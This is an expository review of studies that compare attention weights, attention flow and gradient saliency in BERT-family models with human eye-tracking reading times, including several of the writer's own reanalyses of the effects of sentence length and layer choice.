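In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) based their objections to attention as an explanation mainly on experiments with LSTM models that have a single attention layer. They looked for different weights that led to the same prediction, either by shuffling the original weights or by searching for a set as far from them as possible. In one negative film review, they moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the model still judged the review negative. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention agreed only weakly with gradients, but they objected to the search because Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights one text at a time instead of training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models and found alternative weights that were less extreme and mostly poor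 guides to the important words. A simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation scored 0.91 on film reviews with the original weights and 0.70 with the alternative ones. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation that is plausible to people, but that anyone who wants a faithful account of the model's reasoning should be cautious. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, still maintained that the formal arguments against attention were wrong.

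### How gradient saliency works

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute missed an obvious alternative. They argued that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction can use methods designed to measure that, such as gradient saliency. Gradient saliency takes into account the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step of it.

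Hollenstein and Beinborn took up this suggestion and compared human reading with both saliency and attention. Their saliency score makes use of the task BERT learned in pre-training, and they calculated it as follows:

1. Hide one token of the sentence and run the model, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score for the empty place.
2. Take the score of the correct token, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
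3. Work out how fast that score would change if each number in each input token's embedding changed slightly. For BERT-base, this gives 768 rates of change per token, which together form the token's gradient.
4. Reduce each gradient to one number by taking its length, the square root of the sum of its squares.
5. Do the same with every other token hidden in turn, rescale the results by their maximum, and add up the scores each token has received.

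In symbols, the saliency of token $j$ for predicting the hidden token $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_j} f_{t_i}(X_i) \right\rVert_2$$

where $X_i$ is the sentence with token $i$ hidden, $x_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $f_{t_i}$ is the score of the correct token. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If raising one by 0.01 raised the score by 0.03, and raising the other by 0.01 raised it by 0.04, the gradient would be (3, 4) and its length 5. A word whose embedding could change without affecting the prediction would score 0.

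Bastings and Filippova would call this score "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for how much a word actually contributes to the output. The two can differ, because if the output is 5 times some input and that input is 0, the output is very sensitive to the input but the input contributes nothing. Hollenstein and Beinborn mention one way to measure contribution, multiplying the gradient by the embedding, but did not use it.

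### Saliency and last-layer attention against reading time

Hollenstein and Beinborn used two sets of eye-tracking data. One was the English part of GECO, in which 14 native speakers read a whole novel. The other combined ordinary reading and film reviews from ZuCo with a later release of that corpus, for a total of 30 readers. The researchers tested BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT without fine-tuning. DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT and was trained to imitate it.

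| Score | Corpus | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | GECO | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gradient saliency | ZuCo | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer attention | GECO | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Last-layer attention | ZuCo | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

These are average correlations with the share of total reading time that readers spent on each word, over 4,926 sentences from GECO and 924 from ZuCo. Saliency correlated far more strongly than raw attention in every comparison. In 2025, Mouratidi and Poesio got the same BERT figure for ZuCo, 0.68, for ordinary reading. Hollenstein and Beinborn concluded that human reading patterns correlate strongly with saliency and not with attention, and that saliency may be the more cognitively plausible way to interpret a language model.

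They set aside the differences between the three models because the correlations vary so much from sentence to sentence. But averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of that variation. The standard deviation across GECO's sentences is 0.39, which gives the average a standard error of only about 0.006. ALBERT's lead over BERT in last-layer attention, 0.08 in GECO and 0.26 in ZuCo, is much too large to be noise from sentence-to-sentence variation.

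The success of saliency looks more modest next to the figures for word length and frequency.

| Correlation within sentences | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading time and word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| BERT saliency and word length | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Human reading time and word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| BERT saliency and word frequency | −0.48 | −0.65 |

Simply counting letters predicts reading time better than BERT's saliency does, by 0.69 to 0.54 in GECO and by 0.75 to 0.68 in ZuCo. BERT has no direct information about how long a word is, but long words tend to be rare, and saliency is even more closely tied to frequency than human reading time is. Hollenstein and Beinborn did not test how much of the match remains once length is taken into account. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives a rough idea. For ZuCo it is

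$$\frac{0.68 - 0.75 \times 0.72}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.72^2)}} \approx 0.30$$

and for GECO the same calculation gives about 0.17. These are only estimates, since the inputs are averages over sentences, and controlling for frequency as well could lower them further. They suggest that more than half of the apparent agreement between saliency and gaze comes from word length.

Readers and BERT also both gave more importance to content words, such as nouns and verbs, than to function words, such as "the" and "of". Within individual sentences, saliency varied more from word to word than people's reading time did. Readers of the novel also found "Sherlock Holmes" easier to process when the name had appeared in the previous sentence. BERT could not use that earlier mention because it received each sentence separately.

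### The untested shallower layers

Both studies looked only at the last layer. Sood and colleagues chose it to make XLNet comparable with the LSTM and CNN models, in which attention comes at the end of the computation. Hollenstein and Beinborn followed their example, although their own study included no LSTM or CNN. The evidence against raw attention therefore came from one of XLNet's 24 layers and one of BERT's 12.

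Earlier work gave reason to expect the last layer to do badly. Hollenstein and Beinborn cite findings that attention in the higher layers of transformers is often almost uniform. When every word gets nearly the same weight, tiny differences decide the ranking, so a rank correlation has little meaningful variation to measure.

Another clue comes from a much simpler model that Jain and Wallace tested besides LSTMs. It processes each word separately before attention combines them, and its average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM. They suspected that the LSTM did worse because its attention applies to vectors that already mix information from many words. BERT's first layer is more like the simpler model, since its attention applies to vectors that still represent single tokens. ALBERT's better results are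 also consistent with this, because its last layer has the same parameters as its first and so may be less able to develop a distinct attention pattern.

Hollenstein and Beinborn returned to the question as co-authors of *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl et al., 2022), which compared total reading time in English, Dutch, German and Russian with attention and saliency in BERT models for each language. Their earlier negative result for raw attention was based on the last layer, so this time they tested the first layer too. In most cases, first-layer attention matched reading time about as well as saliency did, while last-layer attention again did worse.

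The highest correlations, around 0.8, came from German readers of biology and physics textbooks, though with only 89 sentences. Word length alone correlated with reading time at 0.85 in the same data. When Morger and colleagues added word length and frequency to the model's scores, their regression predicted reading time better, so the scores had not fully captured these two simple properties of words.

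## First-layer attention in thirty-one models and nine sets of reading data

Four months before Morger and colleagues reported on the first layer in four languages, Bensemann and colleagues compared gaze with attention in every layer of a much larger group of models. They used 31 versions of 11 models as released, without fine-tuning. The group included BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the newer DeBERTa, which handles a word's meaning and position separately when it computes attention. They left out left-to-right models such as GPT-2 because early words in those models cannot attend to later ones.

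The eye-tracking data came from six sources. The first was GECO, including the English sessions of its 19 Dutch bilinguals, and the second was Provo, in which 84 native speakers read 55 short passages. In the third, 48 people read 205 sentences from unpublished novels, and in the fourth, non-native speakers looked for sarcasm in texts of up to 40 words. The last two sources were ZuCo, which has three tasks, and a pair of film-plot studies, making nine comparisons in all. Total reading time was the only measure common to all six sources.

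The researchers scored each word by its column mean in the attention matrix, averaged over all the heads in a layer, so their results apply to layers, not single heads. They correlated each word's share of its sentence's attention with its share of the reading time, pooling all the words of a text. They did not control for word length, frequency or surprisal, so the correlations include any agreement due to these properties.

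### The first layer against the others

Every layer of every model correlated positively with total reading time. The first layer had the highest correlation in 66.2% of cases. Where another layer did better, the first layer's correlation was 0.055 lower on average, and less than 0.082 lower in three quarters of those cases. Even this small gap is probably an overestimate, because the lead of the best of 12 or 24 layers is partly due to chance.

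In BERT-base, the match was strongest in the first layer and declined with depth. Mouratidi and Poesio found the same decline in 2025, from a peak of 0.69 in the first layer for ordinary reading in ZuCo. ALBERT's correlation was virtually the same in every layer.

Bensemann and colleagues attribute the flat curve to ALBERT's shared parameters. Since every layer uses the same matrices, attention weights can differ between layers only if the tokens' vectors do, and Lan and colleagues found that each layer changes these vectors less in ALBERT than in BERT. A word that receives a lot of attention in the first layer is therefore likely to receive a lot in the twelfth.

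Many of the compact models were exceptions to the first-layer rule. ALBERT's exception means little, because its curve is so flat that tiny differences determine which layer is highest. The multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa were also exceptions, and Bensemann and colleagues could only note that other studies had found that multilingual models behave differently.

Because the first layer was usually best or close to it, they used it to compare the models:

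| First-layer correlation with total reading time | BERT-uncased | RoBERTa | ALBERT (version 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | 0.816 | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| Provo | 0.710 | 0.523 | 0.497 |
| ZuCo, ordinary reading | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.580 |
| ZuCo, relation search | 0.324 | 0.291 | 0.325 |

BERT-uncased, which ignores capitalization, had the highest correlation in seven of the nine comparisons. DeBERTa's second version narrowly beat it on GECO, with a correlation of 0.824. BERT-uncased came ninth in the relation search, but that ranking is close to meaningless because all the models scored between 0.289 and 0.348.

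The same twelve people did the ordinary reading and the relation search, so Bensemann and colleagues suspect that the task itself caused the drop. The film-plot studies, in which many readers also had the question in view, produced the next lowest correlations. Mouratidi and Poesio also found a drop when readers were searching, but a much smaller one, from 0.69 to 0.56 for BERT's first layer.

Earlier work found that BERT's middle layers best predict brain activity. Bensemann and colleagues speculate that the shallow layers correspond to text entering through the eyes and the middle layers to later processing. A simpler possibility is that the first layer does well because its vectors still represent individual words, whose length and frequency strongly affect gaze.

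### Size, training and vocabulary

Model size made little difference. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet their correlations were very similar. The same was true of DeBERTa, whose largest versions have 1.5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the smaller ones. A sign test comparing each version with the next smaller one of its type gave a p-value of 0.090, which doesn't rule out a slight trend.

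Training seemed to matter more. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but BERT-uncased matched gaze better in all nine comparisons. Bensemann and colleagues concluded that training helps determine how well a model matches gaze, though the two models' different vocabularies could also affect the scores.

Two other comparisons in the data help separate these influences. Muppet is a version of RoBERTa with a good deal of extra training on classification, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and summarisation. Its correlations were within 0.01 of RoBERTa's in eight of the nine comparisons, so the extra training had almost no effect on how well the first layer matched the reading data. The two English versions of BERT differ mainly in how they treat capital letters and in the resulting vocabulary. They scored 0.710 and 0.668 on Provo, a gap about a fifth as large as the one between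 BERT-uncased and RoBERTa. The way a model prepares its text may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of training.

DeBERTa's score on Provo rose from 0.511 in its first version to 0.708 in its second. Bensemann and colleagues credit a method called scale-invariant fine-tuning, but they used the released models without fine-tuning them, so the improvement may well have another cause.

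BERT also matched gaze better than RoBERTa in newer reading data. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read two responses to each of a series of prompts and chose the one they preferred. Model size again had little effect. Both models correlated best with gaze in the first layer, although their middle layers also did fairly well. Attention matched total reading time and the number of fixations better than the length of the first fixation. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added up the scores of a split word's pieces, whereas Bensemann and colleagues averaged them, so BERT's lead does not depend on that choice.

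A closer match with gaze did not go with better performance. Most of BERT's larger descendants beat it on language benchmarks, and of these only DeBERTa's second version came close to it in matching gaze. Bensemann and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see whether making attention more like gaze would help. They trained BERT to detect sarcasm and added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

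$$L = H(y, \hat{y}) + \alpha\, H(p, \hat{p})$$

The first term measures errors in detecting sarcasm. The second measures how far BERT's first-layer attention $\hat{p}$ departs from a reader's fixation times $p$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The fixation times came from the participant who had detected sarcasm most accurately, in about 90% of cases.

The extra term didn't help. With 693 training examples, it significantly lowered the accuracy of models trained from scratch. It also slightly lowered that of pre-trained BERT, but not significantly. With 70 examples, it made no significant difference. The models had only one reader's fixations on a few hundred short texts to learn from, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether gaze could help with other tasks.

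### A second look at the film plots

Bensemann and colleagues also reanalysed the film-plot data of Sood and colleagues. XLNet's last-layer attention correlated word by word with gaze at 0.428 for the hard plots and 0.327 for the easy ones.

For XLNet, the last layer was no worse than the first. The first-layer correlations, averaged over the two sizes of the model, were 0.369 and 0.287. Sood and colleagues therefore probably didn't miss a better match elsewhere in XLNet by looking only at the last layer, even if they would have missed one in BERT.

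Normalisation made more difference than the choice of layer, since the last-layer correlations were not significant when the researchers normalised by paragraph. The film plots are all similar in length, so the average word's share of a passage hardly varies, while its share of a sentence varies widely. Sentence length may therefore have produced much of the original correlation.

### How much sentence length contributes

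Words in short sentences get a large share of both gaze and attention, whatever the words are. How much this adds to a correlation depends on how much the sentences vary in length. On a logarithmic scale, a word's share is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the length of the sentence and one that depends on how the word compares with its neighbours. If the two parts are independent, the correlation over all words is

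$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{v + r\,s_m s_h}{\sqrt{(v + s_m^2)(v + s_h^2)}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the logarithm of sentence length, $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of the model's and the readers' scores within a sentence, and $r$ is the correlation within a sentence.

With invented but plausible values of 0.36 for $v$, 0.3 for $s_m$ and 0.5 for $s_h$, a model with a within-sentence correlation of 0.5 would get a pooled correlation of 0.83. A model whose attention was uncorrelated with gaze within sentences would still get 0.69. If sentences were much more alike in length, with $v$ at 0.04, the same two models would get 0.59 and 0.21.

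The results for GECO, whose sentences range from 1 to 69 words, are much like those in the first case. BERT-uncased scored 0.816 when Bensemann and colleagues pooled the words, but only about 0.5 at best when Morger and colleagues correlated its attention with gaze sentence by sentence. Morger and colleagues also added up the scores of each word's pieces, but this is unlikely to explain their lower figure, because it should favour long words and raise the correlation. Even the weakest type of model in Bensemann and colleagues' study scored 0.678 on GECO, as expected if all the types shared a large component unrelated to the choice of words.

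Pooling may even change which model matches gaze better. In Bensemann and colleagues' data, the multilingual RoBERTa did worse than the multilingual BERT in all nine comparisons. Brandl and Hollenstein, who calculated a correlation for each reader and sentence, found that the multilingual RoBERTa did better in all 13 languages they tested. On English GECO, the two models were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26.

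Morger and colleagues' regressions provide the clearest evidence on sentence length. For these, they pooled all the words of a corpus, after converting each word's reading time into a share of its sentence's total and taking logarithms. The table shows how much of the variation in reading shares they could explain with the BERT model for each language.

| Corpus | Words per sentence (mean, range) | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Word length and frequency | Word length, frequency and first-layer attention |
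|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, GECO | 10.5 (1–69) | 60% | 59% | 14% | 72% |
| Dutch, GECO | 11.6 (1–60) | 53% | 51% | 16% | 64% |
| English, ZuCo | 19.5 (1–68) | 40% | 39% | 30% | 60% |
| German | 19.5 (5–51) | 47% | 43% | 41% | 79% |
| Russian | 9.4 (5–13) | 10% | 9% | 49% | 51% |

The first and last layers did almost equally well here, even though the last layer was clearly worse within sentences. The obvious similarity is that both layers' scores shrink as sentences get longer. In Russian, where all sentences had between 5 and 13 words, attention explained only about 10% of the variation, although the within-sentence match was similar to that in English GECO.

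In the Russian data, first-layer attention added two percentage points to what word length and frequency explained. In English GECO it added 58, but most of that probably reflects sentence length, which the regression did not include. The Russian corpus has only 143 sentences, but it gives a better idea of how much attention adds beyond word length and frequency.

Morger and colleagues were surprised that gradient saliency explained much less than attention in these regressions (28% in English GECO), although it had done well within sentences. They suggest that saliency's relation to reading time is less linear. Another possible reason is that saliency adds up a word's influence on every other word in the sentence, so it doesn't necessarily shrink in longer sentences, as a word's share of attention or reading time does.

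Sentence length could also have contributed to ALBERT's flat curve. If ALBERT spread its attention almost evenly in every layer, each layer would score about 0.77 with the invented values above, regardless of what its heads had learned. Hollenstein and Beinborn's 2021 result for ALBERT's last layer on GECO, calculated within sentences, was 0.26, far below the roughly 0.74 that Bensemann and colleagues found in all layers. Shared parameters may still explain why the curve is flat, but its height probably depends more on sentence length. A curve calculated within sentences would show whether ALBERT's layers match gaze equally well.

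BERT's decline with depth is consistent with this. A layer that distributes attention unevenly, but not in the way readers do, has a larger $s_m$ without a larger $r$, which lowers the pooled correlation. If $s_m$ rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with $r$ at zero, the pooled correlation in the example would fall from 0.69 to 0.46.

BERT's first layer still has its advantage despite all of this. Morger and colleagues found it within sentences, where differences in sentence length cannot create a correlation. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found it within whole responses, after dividing reading times by the total for the response. Sentence length raises the correlations for every layer, which makes the difference between BERT's first and last layers look smaller than it is.

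### Other languages

Morger and colleagues also compared the BERT model for each language with a single multilingual BERT. In English and Dutch, first-layer attention from the language-specific model matched gaze better, by 0.11 to 0.17. In Russian, the multilingual model did better. Because a multilingual vocabulary covers many languages, it may split English and Dutch words into less natural pieces, which would affect the first layer most directly.

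They found that the choice of corpus mattered more than the language. English and Dutch readers of the same novel produced similar results, while the two English corpora differed considerably. Comparisons between languages therefore need similar texts, and Brandl and Hollenstein used a corpus designed for this. Native speakers of 13 languages read 12 short encyclopedic texts in their own language and 12 texts in English.

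Brandl and Hollenstein used only the first layer of each model. With multilingual BERT, the average correlation for people reading in their native language ranged from 0.27 in English to 0.57 in Greek. Russian, Estonian and Finnish were also above 0.5, while Italian and Dutch were below 0.4. These figures are lower than those of Bensemann and colleagues partly because they come from individual readers rather than from data averaged across readers.

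In most languages, the match was strongest for adjectives and much weaker for verbs, even though readers spent a substantial part of their time on verbs. Korean was the exception, with a much weaker match for adjectives than for nouns, pronouns and verbs. Brandl and Hollenstein had no explanation for this.

### Individual readers

Much of the difference between languages seems to come from how thoroughly people read. Finnish and Turkish build long words out of many parts, and readers skip long words less often. English readers skipped many words, and their gaze had the lowest correlations with the model. Within a single language, people who skipped more words also tended to match the model less closely. The correlation between skipping rate and match was −0.70 in Hebrew, −0.63 in Finnish and −0.59 in Russian.

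Part of this is a side effect of the statistic. Every word a reader skips has a reading time of zero, and a model that gives each word a different score can't reproduce those ties. If a reader skips a fraction $f$ of the words, the highest possible Spearman correlation is about

$$\sqrt{1 - f^3}$$

For a reader who skips half the words, this is 0.94, so the ties alone lower it very little. Brandl and Hollenstein point instead to the broad attention in BERT's first layers, which resembles the gaze of someone who looks at nearly every word. Readers who spent more time on the text also matched the model better, with correlations of 0.19 for native-language reading and 0.32 for English as a second language.

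The comparison between native and second-language readers of English is especially useful because both groups read the same texts and the researchers used the same model, multilingual BERT. The match was 0.26 for native speakers and between 0.30 and 0.34 for second-language readers, depending on their native language. Larger vocabularies went with a weaker match among both second-language readers (a correlation of −0.42) and Dutch speakers reading Dutch (−0.36). Age and gender made no meaningful difference, but all participants were university students, most of them under 30.

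## Attention traced through all layers, compared with a model of eye movements

In BERT's deep layers, each attention weight applies to a vector that already mixes information from many words, which may be why last-layer attention matches gaze so poorly. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues tried a score that traces attention back to the input words, and compared it with a psychological model that simulates readers' eye movements. The traced scores matched gaze nearly as well as the psychological model did, and sometimes better. However, BERT's scores matched gaze about equally well when the trace began in the first layer, which involves almost no tracing.

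### Attention flow in a two-layer network

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat attention as a network of pipes. Each token in each layer is a junction, and each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe to the layer below. The attention flow from a token in a deep layer to an input word is the most that the network can carry between them.

Before computing the flow, Abnar and Zuidema adjust the weights. A transformer layer adds its input to the output of its attention heads, so each token keeps much of its own vector. To reflect this, they average the heads of a layer and combine the resulting matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$:

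$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

The adjustment halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the weight each token gives itself. Suppose that in the second layer of a tiny network, "failed" gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to "the", "treaty" and "failed" itself. The adjustment changes these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the adjusted weights with invented first-layer weights that have been adjusted the same way.

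| Pipes leading down from | to "the" | to "treaty" | to "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "failed", second layer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "the", first layer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "treaty", first layer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "failed", first layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Three routes lead from "failed" in the second layer to the input word "treaty", one through each token in between. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so the flow is

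$$\min(0.1, 0.3) + \min(0.3, 0.6) + \min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.6$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for "the" and 0.8 for "failed". With more layers, routes share pipes, so their capacities no longer add up and an algorithm has to find the maximum. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice as long can take up to sixteen times as long to process.

To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the CLS token's raw attention correlated with these changes at only 0.29, while its attention flow correlated at 0.70. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that flow favours the start of the text in left-to-right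 models. This problem applies to Llama, for which Mouratidi and Poesio later computed flow.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical argument for the method. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a joint payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, to the possible groups of other players. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that the flows through one layer's tokens divide the total flow this way, and that raw attention weights cannot, except in trivial cases. The payoff in their proof is the total flow, which has no direct connection to whether the model's answer is correct.

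Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a gap in the proof, because a network often has more than one maximum flow. Suppose 0.6 units reach a token that gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two words. The words could receive 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.5, for the same total. Computing a separate maximum for each word, as in the earlier example, avoids this ambiguity, but the scores then no longer divide up a single total. The three scores in the earlier example add up to 1.9, while the token's outgoing weights add up to 1.

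### The E-Z Reader

E-Z Reader, first published in 1998, simulates when and where a reader's eyes move. *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements in Nonreading Tasks* (Reichle, Pollatsek and Rayner, 2012) describes a version in which readers attend to one word at a time and identify it in two stages. After the first stage, the familiarity check, the reader starts preparing an eye movement to the next word. After the second, lexical access, the reader's attention moves to that word. Preparing an eye movement takes about 150 milliseconds, so attention usually arrives before the eyes do. If the next word passes its familiarity check early enough, the eyes skip it.

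The average duration of the familiarity check, in milliseconds, is

$$t = 104 - 3.5 \ln(\text{frequency}) - 39 \times \text{predictability}$$

where frequency is the number of occurrences per million words, and predictability is the share of people who can guess the word from the preceding text. An unpredictable word that occurs once per million takes 104 milliseconds, and one that occurs 1,000 times takes about 80. If half of all people could guess the second word, the simulated reader would guess it half the time, reducing the check to zero, and would otherwise need about 60 milliseconds. Published versions differ in their constants, and *Prediction in reading* lists 124, 11.1 and 76.

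The equation has no term for word length, which matters only because letters are harder to see the further they are from the point of fixation. To account for this, the model multiplies the time by 1.15 raised to the power of the letters' average distance from that point, measured in letters. When the eyes are on the middle letter, this adds 18% for a five-letter word and 46% for an eleven-letter word.

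E-Z Reader bases its predictions on a word's length, frequency and predictability, the three properties with the best-established effects on reading time. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *Eyettention II* (2026), which presents a neural network that predicts eye movements.

### Film reviews and biographies

Brandl and colleagues used two parts of ZuCo, the film reviews and the relation search in Wikipedia biographies, and averaged each word's total reading time over the twelve participants. They treat both parts as reading with a task, but Hollenstein and colleagues class the film reviews as normal reading. Participants seldom had to rate a film, so the relation search is the clearer case of reading with a task.

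The transformers were both sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, and T5, a Google model that handles every language task by turning one text into another. For each, the researchers computed attention flow from several layers and the mean attention in the last layer. They also trained a CNN and a network with a single attention layer, both much smaller, from scratch on the tasks. For these two models, they scored words by relevance propagation, which passes shares of a model's output back, layer by layer, to the input.

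Brandl and colleagues ran the E-Z Reader 1,000 times with its default settings. Its predictability values came from a language model that uses only the previous four words, rather than from people's guesses. As a baseline, they used the negative logarithm of each word's probability in the British National Corpus, which gives rarer words higher scores.

| Average correlation with reading time within sentences | Film reviews | Relation search |
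|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word frequency | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT-base, flow from last layer | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT-large, flow from last layer | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| T5, flow from last layer | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, flow from last layer | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Single attention layer, relevance | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CNN, relevance | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer mean | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| BERT-base, last-layer mean | 0.11 | 0.09 |
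| T5, last-layer mean | 0.07 | 0.19 |

BERT's attention flow performed about as well as the E-Z Reader, which did slightly better on the film reviews and slightly worse in the relation search. Brandl and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. Mean attention in the last layer was a weak predictor for every transformer, as Hollenstein and Beinborn had found for BERT a year earlier.

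On the film reviews, word frequency did almost as well as the E-Z Reader and slightly better than BERT. Word frequency doesn't take context into account, so for these sentences attention flow gives no evidence that BERT's attention captures anything about gaze beyond which words are rare. BERT led word frequency by 0.15 in the relation search, but some of that lead may come from a weakness in the baseline, because frequency is a poor guide to the names that fill Wikipedia biographies. Names are rare in the British National Corpus, and Brandl and colleagues note that the baseline overrates them as a result.

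The table has no baseline for word length, which alone reached 0.75 in Hollenstein and Beinborn's larger ZuCo sample, higher than any score in the table. Brandl and colleagues did not test whether flow improves on frequency and length combined, so their correlations show how well flow predicts gaze but not how much it adds to those two measures.

### Forty-eight sentences read twice

ZuCo's participants read 48 Wikipedia sentences twice, once in each task, so any difference between the two columns below for these sentences must come from the readers.

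| Correlation with reading time | Ordinary reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, flow from last layer | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, flow from last layer | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word frequency | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, flow from last layer | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, flow from last layer | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BERT, last-layer mean | 0.12 | 0.12 |

BERT's attention flow predicted people's gaze in ordinary reading almost as well as their own gaze in the relation search did (0.72), and clearly better than the E-Z Reader or word frequency did.

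Attention flow, word frequency and the E-Z Reader all matched reading patterns less well when participants searched for a relation than when they read normally. Brandl and colleagues conclude that these scores reflect the general statistics of reading, and that transformer flow does not capture how a task changes reading. This is plausible, but participants were also seeing the sentences for the second time, and they read faster when searching. Fewer fixations per word make the averages noisier, which lowers every correlation, even for scores unrelated to the task.

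The last-layer means of RoBERTa, T5 and fine-tuned BERT rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in the relation search. Brandl and colleagues suggest that pre-training may specialise the later heads for solving tasks. The evidence for this is thin, especially as the mean for BERT without fine-tuning stayed at 0.12. The 48 sentences contain only about a thousand words, so a correlation near 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.03.

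### Why the starting layer hardly matters

Brandl and colleagues computed attention flow in BERT-base from the first, sixth and twelfth layers. The correlations within sentences were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 for the film reviews, and 0.60, 0.57 and 0.61 for the relation search. In BERT-large, flow from the middle and last layers gave the same correlations to two decimal places.

Every route from a deep layer to an input word ends with a pipe in the first layer, so the first layer limits what can arrive. In the example network, the pipes into the input word "failed" have capacities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so no more than 0.9 can reach the word, however many layers lie above them. The route through "treaty" carries 0.1 whether the second-layer weight above it is 0.3 or 0.8. Where the upper layers have spare capacity, the flow depends mainly on the first layer, even if it starts in the twelfth. The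 stable correlations therefore don't mean that all of BERT's layers resemble human gaze equally. Brandl and colleagues similarly attribute the stability to flow keeping only the smallest value along a path.

RoBERTa's results show that the deeper layers can still make some difference. Its correlation for the film reviews fell from 0.55 with first-layer flow to 0.46 with sixth-layer flow, then recovered to 0.52. Some attention weights in its middle layers may be small enough to restrict the flow. But a low score for sixth-layer flow could result from any of the first six layers, so flow cannot show which layer contains a human-like pattern.

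Flow from the first layer requires no tracing, because only one connection links each token to each input word. It equals raw attention with the adjustment for the token's own vector. When flow is averaged over all $n$ tokens in a sentence, the adjustment halves each word's raw attention score and adds $0.5/n$, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

Tracing attention through the eleven layers after the first raised BERT's correlation with gaze by only 0.01 in the relation search and not at all on the film reviews. This weakens Brandl and colleagues' argument that researchers need to capture a transformer's layered structure to get scores that compete with cognitive models. The correlation differed much more between the first layer and the last, as Bensemann and colleagues also found by measuring raw attention in each layer. For predicting gaze with BERT, a simple average of first-layer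 attention would probably work as well as attention flow, with far less computation.

The single-layer attention model supports the same conclusion. Its relevance scores matched gaze only moderately, but the full results include another set of scores, apparently its raw attention weights, which correlated with reading time at 0.54 for the film reviews and 0.61 for the relation search. BERT's attention flow also reached 0.61 for the relation search. Attention applied directly to word vectors can evidently match gaze well without multiple layers or BERT's pre-training, although this model did start from ready-made word vectors.

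Averaging might also have hidden a good head in BERT's last layer, so Brandl and colleagues picked the head that correlated best with gaze in each sentence. It still generally did worse than attention flow, even though the best of twelve heads benefits from chance and was chosen using the same reading times it was supposed to predict. This rules out a consistently human-like head in the last layer, but not in the other eleven layers.

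### Fine-tuning

Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned both sizes of BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to identify relations in Wikipedia sentences. The training data excluded the sentences that ZuCo's participants had read. BERT-base reached 76% accuracy on sentiment and 78% on relations. If people and models adapt to a task in the same way, fine-tuning should have brought BERT's attention closer to readers' gaze.

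Fine-tuning made no significant difference. BERT-base's last-layer flow stayed at 0.63 for the film reviews and went from 0.61 to 0.60 for the relation search. BERT-large's figures were the same to two decimal places before and after.

Flow is poorly suited to detecting the effects of fine-tuning, however. Brandl and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning hardly alters attention before the later layers, while flow depends heavily on the first. BERT-large's last-layer mean fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for the film reviews and from 0.14 to −0.06 for the relation search. In the 48 repeated sentences, though, BERT-base's last-layer mean rose from 0.12 to 0.23 for the relation search. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the last layer in ways that did not show up in flow, but without consistently bringing it closer to gaze.

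The fine-tuning was also light. For sentiment, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, was 0.000001 for BERT-base and half that for BERT-large. Devlin and colleagues had recommended rates at least twenty times as high. The null result shows that light fine-tuning leaves attention flow unchanged, but it provides little evidence about the deeper heads, which Zou and colleagues examined separately in models trained on exam questions.

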